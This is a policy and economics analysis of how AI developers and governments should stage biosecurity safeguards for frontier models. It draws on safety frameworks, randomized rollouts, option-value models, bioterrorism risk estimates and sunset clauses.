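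Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each threshold for a model's dangerous capabilities with a standard its safeguards must meet. For example, a developer might promise that if novices do twice as well with its model as without it, it won't release the model until its filter stops 99% of a fixed set of attacks. If the filter stopped only 97%, the developer would delay the release. Companies would also have to decide how much risk they accept, and none of the 12 companies scored as high as 25% on that.

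Anthropic has loosened its rule on pausing since that study first appeared. Under version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan argued that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

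Anthropic now relies more on publishing its reasoning. It promises a report on overall risk every three to six months, a public list of safety goals, and points at which senior leaders and the board can veto a large advance in capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and accuses the company of breaking promises that others had relied on.

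The criticism is fair, although a firm threshold has limited use when the tests cannot show whether a model has crossed it. Regular reports could reveal a growing problem sooner. They would be more convincing if the policy did not change between them, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

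OpenAI makes firmer written commitments, requiring safeguards at High and promising to halt at Critical. But its 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies' caution therefore depends partly on what their rivals do. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards weaken across the industry.

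Google DeepMind's framework sets Critical Capability Levels, which resemble the other companies' thresholds, with an alert threshold below each one. Marshall and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not the critical level, and that the company added precautionary protections. Under the 2025 version of the framework, the company must internally approve a written safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a critical level. The early alert is sensible because it gives the company time to prepare a safeguard before it would have to pause.

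Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to go ahead only if they judge the serious risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps that can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. They must also give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

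California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law could encourage developers to promise less in their frameworks, because they would then have fewer commitments to violate.

Few of these rules specify when a developer should go back a stage. Eslamimehr proposes that each release have a signed document containing the test results, unresolved findings, limits, rollback plans and an expiry date. The proposal is still mainly a design on paper, but the expiry date is a good idea. If approval lapsed after 60 days, the developer would have to check whether a safeguard had weakened, as GPT-5.5's apparently did.

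*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The same is true of biological misuse, and in the United States holding a model back is still mostly voluntary.

### Randomizing the order of a rollout

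Other things usually change at the same time as a safeguard. OpenAI, for instance, released a more capable GPT-Rosalind when it opened the programme worldwide. A developer can separate the effect of a safeguard from other changes by choosing at random who gets it first. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and use it when every hospital will eventually adopt a new procedure.

Suppose a developer plans to move 400 research organisations to a new biology classifier. It divides them at random into four groups of 100 and moves one group every two weeks. For the first two weeks, one group has the new classifier and the other three have the old one. A news story or an update to the main model would affect all four groups, so a difference in blocked requests between the first group and the others must come from the classifier or from chance. If volunteers went first instead, the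 first group might contain the most careful organisations and make the classifier look better than it is.

The method works well for measuring how often safeguards block harmless requests. If the old classifier blocked 4% of harmless biology requests and the new one blocked 3%, the improvement would be easy to see with 10,000 independent requests for each classifier, because the margin of error on the difference would be about half a percentage point. Requests from the same organisation tend to be alike, which widens the margin, but a large developer could collect many more than 10,000 requests.

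A developer that drew lots to decide which accounts get a new filter would learn almost nothing about real attacks. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, most samples of 10,000 requests would contain none. The developer could ask testers to send the same planted questions from accounts in every group, but this would measure only whether the filter catches those questions, not whether attackers give up. Someone planning harm could also open accounts until one was assigned to the less protected group. Drawing lots therefore suits vetted organisations better than the general public.

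None of the developers in the five cases appears to have randomized a rollout. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a useful model for randomizing credibly. An independent statistician used random numbers published by NIST to assign participants, following a plan registered in advance, so nobody could quietly choose who went into which group. A developer could do the same with little effort.

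### The case for independent evaluators

SecureBio wants outside organisations to do more of the measuring. Developers currently decide how much access outside testers get and often what they may examine, and no general rule obliges developers to act on the findings.

SecureBio uses the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June as a warning. US officials raised their concerns about the model's safeguards in informal talks, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. SecureBio thinks a similar scramble over biology would be more dangerous, because biological ability is harder to measure than skill at hacking. It makes three proposals:

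- The US government should require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submit their models and deal with the risks found would get some protection from lawsuits.
- Technical bodies should standardise the tests, so that scores from different models and dates are comparable.
- National rules should keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

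The protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to look for problems early. It could also reward them for passing a weak test, so it depends on the second proposal. A 2026 Virginia law directs a state commission to study the feasibility of a voluntary version, in which expert bodies would check AI systems and award a seal of approval.

SecureBio's examination of GPT-5.5 shows how little an outside evaluator may be able to determine. SecureBio had access to early versions for one week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filter switched off. This setup worked well for measuring the model's knowledge, but it prevented SecureBio from drawing a clear conclusion about how accurately the finished product would refuse requests. Three experts spent about 22 hours questioning the model. They did not test jailbreaks systematically, and SecureBio remained unsure whether the safeguards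 would withstand a highly motivated user.

SecureBio has an interest in independent tests becoming compulsory, because it would probably gain work and influence. It also needs developers' cooperation to do its present work, which could discourage it from criticizing them harshly. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence. SecureBio acknowledges that its proposals leave open who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold, what should happen next, and whether some capabilities need firm limits. Until somebody has that authority, a developer could release a model despite an alarming independent report.

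## The costs and benefits of staging

Each evaluation delays the next stage. In the meantime, the people due for that stage go without the new safeguard, or without the access they would gain if the developer relaxed an old one. Staging is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh the harm from this delay.

The most obvious benefit of staging is that it limits the effects of mistakes. Anthropic's prototype filter refused about 44% of requests, but in a trial on a tenth of users it would have stopped only about 4% of all traffic. A slow rollout also leaves time to learn and fix problems. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds that governments and researchers can use the extra time to write laws, improve AI safety or develop vaccines.

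The costs of staging are easy to overlook because they often fall on people outside the trial. When a developer tightens a safeguard in stages, everyone outside the first group has weaker protection for months. Scientists outside the first group have to wait when a developer loosens a safeguard in stages, as many biologists did while Anthropic narrowed its block on Claude Fable 5. Even the prospect of new rules can discourage research. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Laboratories that don't know whether they will get access to a model may also drop projects, though nobody seems to have measured this.

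Attackers can also move to systems that the safeguard hasn't reached, such as DNA suppliers that don't yet screen, so covering half the systems may give much less than half the protection of covering them all. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of a RAND report, describes attackers who try several AI models and suppliers, so that each company sees only an ambiguous part of the pattern.

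### Option value

Delaying an irreversible decision until more information arrives has a benefit that economists call option value, and that environmental economists often call quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between developing land and preserving it before the full environmental cost is known. An owner who waits can still preserve the land if she learns that it is more valuable untouched, but if she has already built on it, the information comes too late.

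Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In an invented example, a factory costs 1,000 to build and will turn out to be worth either 1,800 or 400, with equal probability. The firm will learn which in a year. If it builds now, its expected profit is 100. If it waits, it will build only in the good case, so it has a one in two chance of making 800, for an expected profit of 400. Ignoring interest and a year's lost income, the option to wait is worth 300.

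Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two theories measure the same thing:

option value = E[max(A, N)] − max(E[A], E[N]).

Here A is the value of acting, N is the value of not acting, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the value a decision-maker can expect if she learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the value she can expect if she has to choose using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because she could always ignore the new information.

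According to the OECD, option value depends on three conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A developer that already knows a filter works gains nothing by waiting, and neither does one that will never find out. Even when all three conditions hold, the irreversible step may be right. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual.

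### A small model of a rollout

A developer can use the same reasoning to decide when to stage a safeguard. The values below are invented, and the units could be money or any other measure of benefit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the safeguard is good, meaning that it does more good than harm | 0.8 |
| g | Monthly gain from full use if it is good | 10 |
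| l | Monthly loss from full use if it is bad | 5 |
| T | Months until the developer learns which it is | 3 |
| H | Total months that matter | 36 |
| f | Fraction of users covered in the first stage | 0.1 |

Suppose the developer can withdraw the safeguard at no cost. If it covers everyone at once, it gains pg − (1 − p)l a month on average until it learns the truth. It then keeps a good safeguard for the remaining H − T months and withdraws a bad one. The expected total is

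T[pg − (1 − p)l] + pg(H − T).

With a staged start, only the fraction f has the safeguard for the first T months. After that the developer extends it to everyone or withdraws it, so the second part of the total is the same:

fT[pg − (1 − p)l] + pg(H − T).

Subtracting the second total from the first gives the advantage of acting fully at once:

(1 − f)T[pg − (1 − p)l].

Now suppose the developer can never withdraw anything it has introduced. Acting fully at once commits it for the whole period, with an expected total of H[pg − (1 − p)l]. With a staged start, a good safeguard covers the fraction f for T months and everyone afterwards. A bad one goes no further, but the fraction f has to live with it for all H months. The expected total is

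pg[fT + (H − T)] − (1 − p)flH,

and the advantage of acting fully at once becomes

(1 − f)[pgT − (1 − p)lH].

The two formulas differ only in how long a bad safeguard does damage, which is T months if the developer can withdraw it and H months if not. With the invented numbers, this difference reverses the answer.

| | Full start | Staged start | Advantage of the full start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal is free | 285 | 266.1 | +18.9 |
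| Nothing can be withdrawn | 252 | 262.8 | −10.8 |

The developer also needs much more confidence in a safeguard that it cannot withdraw. Introducing the safeguard in full at the start is better when its chance of being good exceeds one in three if the developer can withdraw it freely, or about 86% if it cannot withdraw it.

Option value explains the second row. A full start would gain an average of 21 during the first three months. Waiting gives up that gain but avoids a one in five chance of losing 5 a month for the other 33 months. The option value is the expected loss avoided, 33, which exceeds the forgone gain by 12. A staged start holds back nine-tenths of users, so it gets nine-tenths of this net benefit, or 10.8.

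By the same reasoning, a developer that couldn't withdraw anything would do even better by skipping the first stage and waiting three months, which would gain it 264 compared with 262.8 from the staged start. This odd result comes from the model's assumption that the developer learns the truth after three months whether or not anybody uses the safeguard.

### How fast a small trial teaches

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that only a project can produce from information that arrives independently of it. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, but biologists can study the plants on a piece of land without anyone building on it. Fisher and Hanemann think the second kind is more common in environmental decisions.

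A developer can learn about jailbreaks without a first stage, because invited experts can attack a classifier before any customer encounters it. Learning how often the classifier interrupts honest biologists is much harder without running it on their requests, although the developer can do this in shadow mode, where the classifier runs without blocking anyone.

A small start may produce information slowly when the information comes only from real use. Gans assumes in his model that the chance of discovering a harm grows with the share of the economy that has adopted AI. This can justify fast adoption even when society expects a loss at first. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also causes damage of 3 in each. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. Society stops if the damage appears. There is a 60% chance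 that it doesn't, in which case society continues and gains another 1 in the second period. Counting that later gain at 90% of its value adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The expected total is +0.34 because the value of learning whether adoption is harmful exceeds the expected initial loss.

That calculation holds only if adoption can be reversed. If it can't, Gans finds that a partial start can be best, because it reveals some of the harm and limits how much becomes permanent. The model deals with ordinary harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, so it gives little guidance on pandemics.

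Slower learning can also reverse the result for irreversible safeguards. Suppose the trial on a tenth of users takes 12 months instead of three to show whether the safeguard is good. A full start then beats a staged one by 54, even though the developer can't withdraw the safeguard, because a good safeguard would reach most users nine months later. With these numbers, a staged start without withdrawal is better only if the trial takes less than four and a half months.

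Whether a small trial is slow depends on what it is meant to measure. Within days, a large developer could collect enough requests from a tenth of its users to estimate the false positive rate, and including every user would hardly improve the estimate. But a rare failure that affects one kind of laboratory might not appear in the small trial at all. Fisher and Hanemann make the more general point that the right size for a trial depends on how quickly the returns from enlarging it diminish.

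The model also assumes that covering a tenth of users gives a tenth of the protection, which is false if attackers can easily move. Suppose the first stage covers half of all DNA suppliers and attackers all switch to the other half. The first stage then gives no protection but still inconveniences honest customers. With free withdrawal, the advantage of acting fully at once rises from 10.5 to 22.5. Without withdrawal, a staged start goes from being 6 better than acting fully at once to being 6 worse.

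Other economists have studied whole technologies instead of single safeguards. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a possible disaster over time, regardless of how many industries use the technology. They find that adoption should start slowly and accelerate only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Adoption should often be slower for a more powerful technology, because it could do more damage. They also suggest that it may be better to ban the technology where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen, which resembles opening the most dangerous biology topics last.

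Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to expand a technology that society cannot take back. The company may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from harm than everyone else. They prove that the regulator can best protect against the worst case with an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the technology may spread in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Among equally protective policies, it is the only one that the regulator would never have a good reason to abandon later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar result for quotas that tighten or loosen with the regulator's beliefs.

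For an AI model with biological abilities, a speed limit might restrict how many new users get unfiltered access each month. This is close to a staged rollout with gates, except that a regulator sets the pace instead of the developer. The limit would work only as well as the evidence used to adjust it, and that evidence is very weak for catastrophes.

### Catastrophes that a trial won't reveal

Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, assumes that a period without incident is evidence of safety. For rare catastrophes, that evidence is very weak. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that open access adds a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe or adds no chance at all. After three months of open access without a catastrophe, the probability that access is dangerous falls from 50% to 49.94%. A trial with a tenth of users would provide even less evidence. Developers therefore have to learn about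 this danger from tests of the model and its safeguards.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives one of the few published estimates of what such tests imply for the actual risk. The estimate covers attackers who work alone or in very small groups, and assumes an AI system that enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a complex virus and also helps them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

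These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the report, and their median estimates were lower, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the web page for the same report, gives these lower probabilities but puts the damage at $120 billion.

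Righetti's increase of 0.85 percentage points a year is about 0.07% a month, which can serve as an example of how a catastrophe changes the model. Suppose a developer is loosening access to an AI model. Now g is the monthly gain to research and l is the ordinary harm if wider access turns out badly. Let q be the extra monthly chance of a catastrophe with full access, and L its cost. If the developer can withdraw the access, and the extra danger ends when it does, opening fully at once beats a staged opening by

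(1 − f)T[pg − (1 − p)l − qL].

With q at 0.07% and the other values as before, the result depends on the size of L.

| Cost of the catastrophe (L) | Expected cost per month (qL) | Advantage of opening fully at once | Monthly value of full access after a good trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +18.9 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | +9.5 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 20,000 | 14 | −18.9 | −4 |

Staging is better when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 10,000, which is 1,000 times the monthly gain to research. In the last row, the developer shouldn't open access to everyone even after a successful trial. The trial would show that scientists benefit and ordinary harms are small, but staging would only have delayed the danger of a catastrophe, not reduced it. The developer would need a better safeguard or stricter vetting to reduce q.

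The table makes opening access quickly look better than it is, because people keep what they have learned after the developer withdraws access. If the added danger from the first three months lasts for all 36 months, staging becomes the better choice at a cost of only about 3,100. But Righetti's increase comes from AI systems in general, and a single product might add only a small part of it.

The possibility of a catastrophe counts against tightening safeguards in stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be 1.25%, or 0.4% with both protected AI models and compulsory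 DNA screening. Assuming that partial coverage gives proportional protection, if governments and companies introduced those measures for a tenth of users and waited three months before covering the rest, the delay would add about 0.19 percentage points to the chance of such an epidemic, or at least 190 expected deaths.

### A disputed probability

These calculations depend on a probability that experts dispute. In the same survey, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without assuming any new AI abilities, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

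Taken literally, the survey implied that the risk was already close to 1.5%. A later survey suggests that few people believed this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3%. The respondents and the exact definition differed between the surveys, but the experts in the first may well have overestimated how much a good test score would matter.

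The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI didn't help beginners complete the central tasks, barely changed the estimate. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to succeed, but only 5% did. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again, the median risk estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 didn't change their forecasts. The trial appears to have surprised them about beginners' skills without settling how much those skills matter for an outbreak. Both surveys also count accidents as human-caused, so the figures overstate the risk from deliberate misuse.

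The middle half of the first forecasts in the later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, that range corresponds to 5 to 1,000 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that removed the whole risk but had drawbacks equivalent to 100 deaths a year would seem worthwhile at the high end of the range but not at the low end.

The historical record gives sceptics some support. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that biological attacks remain extremely rare, even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine each year. Skill alone evidently doesn't lead people to attack. Righetti already allows for this by assuming that only about 0.3 in every million PhD biologists with laboratory experience would try to make a virus in a given year. But even at a very low rate, there would be more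 attempts if AI greatly increased the number of capable people, and nobody knows whether those additional people would be as peaceful as today's biologists.

### Whether to pay before the danger is proven

RAND's August 2026 report argues for investing early anyway. It concentrates on disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. In a podcast from RAND (2026), its lead author, Steph Guerra, points out that the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, compared with about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19. According to RAND, the strategy has nine measures:

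- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive ones.
- One expands the screening of products and customers to cover more of the materials needed for a weapon.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, better methods of identifying the attacker and a rapid response to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

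RAND wants several layers partly because attackers differ. Someone working alone may give up if they can't get materials or instructions. A state programme can probably get both, so governments have to persuade it that an attack wouldn't be worth it or that they would catch whoever was responsible. Sharing warning signs could also expose an attacker who spreads requests across several companies.

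Some of the measures will take years to build, so governments that wait until the danger is undeniable will face it without protection while they build them. RAND also finds that several of the measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone, and international agreements tend to be slow.

*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post from the University of Virginia, calls restricting AI tools over speculative misuse "scientifically and economically counterproductive", because the same tools speed up work on vaccines and basic research into disease. It recommends the National Academies' if-then strategy instead. The post also argues that designing a new self-replicating pathogen is far beyond current AI. In an experiment mentioned on RAND's podcast, AI models designed entirely new viruses, but these infect only bacteria, so the post could still be right about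 viruses that infect people.

Assessments of the danger have sometimes changed faster than a government could build safeguards. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a review by researchers from several universities and AI companies found no immediate risk in December 2024. By April 2025, OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its High threshold. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance in a trial about acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53. This shows that companies' assessments can change within months, but not that the danger was real, since the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for beginners.

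The two sides are partly talking about the burdens of different measures. Building a monitoring system or a platform for vetted access gives a government the option to restrict something later, while restricting a tool or dataset today immediately burdens scientists. The blog post's objection is strong against early restrictions but much weaker against early construction. Construction still costs money that nobody can recover if the system turns out to be unnecessary, so the value of keeping options open can also be a reason to delay the spending.

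Whether a government should start building a measure now or wait depends partly on how long the measure takes to build and how much it costs. Suppose, in another invented example, that there is a 30% chance that AI becomes dangerous in a year's time, that the danger would cause an expected loss of 10 a month, and that everyone would recognise it as soon as it began. A measure that a government can switch on in a day can wait until then. A measure that takes two years to build would arrive 12 months after the danger begins if work starts now, and 24 months after if work starts in a year. Starting now therefore saves an expected 0.3 × 12 × 10 = 36, but there is a 70% chance that the money is wasted. If the measure costs 40, the expected waste is 28, so the government should start now. If it costs 60, the expected waste is 42, so the government should wait.

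Guerra accepts that restrictions could slow science. She told Axios that she wants large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can use the most dangerous datasets. Tiered access would reduce the burden on research, although legitimate scientists would still have to apply and wait.

RAND's announcement gives no cost for the nine measures, and none of the AI developers in the five cases appears to have estimated the value of the research its safeguards delayed. The published estimates of harm give only a rough idea of how much would be worth spending. If the nine measures removed a tenth of the extra risk in Righetti's scenario, they would be worth about $10 billion a year. The low end of the forecasters' middle range is one-sixtieth of their median. If the risk were smaller by that factor, the same measures would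 be worth about $170 million a year.

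## When a reversible measure should not be staged

The drawbacks of staging a reversible measure often outweigh the benefits. A measure is reversible if somebody can withdraw it quickly and cheaply, with little lasting effect. For example, a developer that tightens a filter can restore the old one within days, whereas a government that needs two years to build a safeguard has to commit early.

The argument against staging applies when a developer can easily withdraw a safeguard, expects it to do more good than harm, and can evaluate it while it covers everyone. A trial phase then mostly delays the safeguard for everyone outside the trial. In an invented example, a company receives 100 harmful biology requests a month. Its present classifier catches 60 of them, and a new version should catch 80. If the company tries the new version on a tenth of its users for three months, it answers about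 54 harmful requests that a full launch would have blocked. A full launch may wrongly block more students, but the company can restore the old version just as quickly. Under the earlier formula for free withdrawal, a full launch is better whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, makes the bolder argument that lawmakers are often wrong to introduce a reversible policy in small steps and judge each step before taking the next, as the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke recommended. His reason is that a government can drop a bad policy after a year and keep a good one indefinitely. In his example, the existing policy yields $50 a year. A new one costs $20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of yielding $120 a year and an 80% chance of yielding nothing, so on average it is much worse. But if benefits lose 10% of their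 value with each year of delay, trying the new policy first is worth about $585 over the long run, compared with $500 for keeping the old one. If the government needs four years to find out whether the new policy works, trying it is worth only about $495, so keeping the old policy is better.

Listokin's example is a good reason to try a policy, but not necessarily on everybody. If a government could learn just as much from a single town, trying the policy only there would limit the loss if it failed. The case for applying a biosecurity filter to everyone from the start therefore depends on the filter being an improvement on average, because leaving people out would then forgo some of the benefit.

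A safeguard introduced all at once can still be tested. The 2022 essay *We Test An Imagined Regulatory Future* calls it immensely important to measure a rule's effects in advance and continuously. Anthropic made its ASL-3 decision after months of attacks by invited testers, and the classifiers then covered every Opus 4 customer from the first day.

The developer also has to check that a safeguard is running everywhere it should be. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for these chats for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026 and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. A staged rollout would not necessarily have revealed the gap, but sending test questions through every route to the model might have.

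### An end date and a test, set in advance

A developer that introduces a safeguard in full should decide beforehand when to review it and what evidence would lead to its withdrawal. Otherwise a block can become permanent because nobody gets round to removing it. Legislators deal with this through sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. Listokin favours these clauses because inertia then leads to change instead of keeping a bad law in force.

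In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) describe a conditional sunset, under which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it works. If the evaluation is favourable, the law can continue automatically or still need a vote. Underhill and Ayres think this could help people who disagree about a law to accept it, since each side expects the evaluation to support its view.

The most important choice for an AI safeguard is what happens if nobody evaluates it. A filter costs its developer money and annoys some customers, so if it expired without an evaluation, the developer would have a reason not to do one. Listokin suggests a "penalty sunset", in which an unpleasant rule takes effect if legislators fail to act. For a biology filter, the penalty could be that the filter stays on and the developer may not sell the model to new customers until an outside organisation has done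 the evaluation. When a filter expires, the previous one should replace it so that the model is never left unprotected.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Kysar (2011) argues that they tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Underhill and Ayres cite a survey which found that twelve US states had abandoned sunset reviews of their agencies, partly because of the cost and heavy lobbying. They also note that when parts of the Patriot Act, the US anti-terrorism law of 2001, expired in 2015, Congress passed a replacement within days. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, finds that sunsets work best when people believe the law will expire and when renewal is an active choice. Otherwise, he writes, they become "symbolic deadlines". An AI developer's review date is symbolic in this sense if the developer sets it and can move it without explanation.

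Ranchordás (2015) recommends temporary rules, with systematic testing and review, when regulators cannot predict how an innovative product will turn out. She also suggests a "sunrise clause", under which regulators announce a rule now but delay its start so that companies can adapt. That could suit DNA suppliers that need new software, but it is of little use for a classifier setting, because users have nothing to install.

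### Which measures are easiest to undo

The table lists measures from easiest to hardest to undo. The last two rows cover decisions to give up a safeguard, because developers and scientists face these alongside the others.

| Measure | Reason for its place | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send | The developer changes one number | Work that users postponed |
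| Classifier settings | The developer can move the cut-off at once, but may need days to retrain and deploy the classifier | Questions that went unanswered |
| Logging of requests | The developer can stop recording at once, but has to find and delete what it already holds | Leaked records, or copies that other people obtained |
| Identity checks | The developer can drop the check, but an outside verification firm may also hold the documents | Personal data, and users who left |
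| Withheld training data | The data still exist, but the developer has to train the model again | The cost of training, and research done with a weaker model |
| Legal duties | Officials or legislators have to agree on a change | Money spent on compliance, and businesses that depend on the rule |
| Published hazard data | The publisher can take down the page but cannot collect the copies | The information |
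| Released weights | The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards or train the model further | The model and everything people build from it |

Some legal duties are harder to change than others. Listokin ranks constitutional amendments in the United States as the hardest policies to change, followed by statutes and then agency rules. The 2024 DNA-screening framework was easier to change than most statutes, since a single executive order was enough to start its replacement. A screening law passed by Congress would be more durable, which is useful if the law is good but also a reason to include a review date in case it isn't.

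A measure is usefully reversible when the people responsible for it can withdraw it but attackers cannot. A safeguard is weaker if outsiders can easily undo it. Researchers partly undid the withholding of training data from Evo 2, but that does not move withheld data up the table.

The order of the last two rows is debatable. Released weights come last because one model can help with many tasks and its users can keep improving it. But published hazard data may do more damage in the long run, because facts about a virus stay true after newer models have surpassed the released one.

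### What remains after a withdrawal

Listokin gives two reasons a policy can be hard to reverse: the costs of introducing it can't be recovered, and its effects can last after it ends. A new classifier setting costs little to introduce, but its lasting effects may be much larger. A developer can easily overlook those effects and conclude from the low cost that the whole measure is reversible.

A patient who asked Claude Fable 5 about a blood test in June 2026 probably got an answer from a weaker model. If that answer missed something and she put off seeing a doctor, the improved filter in August came too late to help her. A doctoral student who lost two months on a project may have missed a grant deadline. Personal data can also outlast the policy that required them, especially if they leak before the developer deletes them.

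The most important lasting effect for biosecurity may be a change in laboratories' habits. If a filter keeps interrupting a laboratory's work, the laboratory may buy its own computers and install an open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests. It then has little reason to return when the developer relaxes the filter, and the developer can no longer monitor how it uses AI. If 2% of the remaining laboratories left for good each month, the developer would lose about 59 in three months by applying the filter to 1,000 laboratories, but about 6 by testing it on 100.

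Some legal scholars see the lasting effects of temporary rules as a possible advantage. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes temporary law as a nudge that steers people towards better choices without forcing them permanently. A few months of compulsory record-keeping might get laboratories into the habit of keeping records. But a temporary filter on a model could also get them into the habit of avoiding that model, so a developer should check what people do after a measure ends.

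Staging is not always the better choice when a measure has lasting effects. In another of Listokin's examples, a new policy costs $20 and has a 60% chance of yielding $120 a year, and within a year the government will learn whether it works, even if it waits. If the new policy could never be changed, waiting would be worth about $874 and starting now $700. If the government could revise either choice after four years, starting now would be worth about $837 and waiting about $775. For a measure that is only partly reversible, a developer can often weigh the lasting harm along with the measure's other disadvantages and choose whichever option is better on average.

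Listokin's argument for bold experiments does not extend to loosening a filter, because a developer cannot take back dangerous answers by tightening it again. He distinguishes catastrophic harm from irreversible harm and thinks experiments can still be worthwhile when a catastrophe is short-lived, such as a financial loss from which an economy recovers. A deadly epidemic is catastrophic, and the deaths it causes are irreversible.

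A single update can also tighten a filter on some subjects and loosen it on others. A developer might call such an update an improvement and release it to everyone at once, even though the newly permitted subjects need an evaluation before each wider release. The developer should test both versions on the same questions and treat the update as a loosening for every kind of dangerous request that only the old version blocked.

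### Reasons to stage a reversible measure anyway

Introducing a safeguard for all users at once can create more work than a developer's staff can handle. If a new filter leads to 30,000 complaints a week and the reviewers can read 4,000, many honest users will wait months for a correction. But most blocks don't need immediate human review, especially if a weaker model answers instead. The developer can apply the automatic block to everyone, read a random sample of complaints to find common mistakes, and respond first to people who report urgent medical problems. It makes sense to introduce account bans and applications for exemptions more slowly, because they do need individual attention.

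Applying a new filter to everyone at once removes the comparison group that a randomized rollout would provide. A developer can still measure wrongful blocks by running the old filter in shadow mode and comparing the two filters' decisions on the same requests. This doesn't show whether the new filter delays research or drives users away. To measure those effects, the developer could leave a random 5% of vetted organisations on the old filter for a month. The new filter would still cover everyone else from the first day, whereas a trial on a tenth of users would leave 90% without it.

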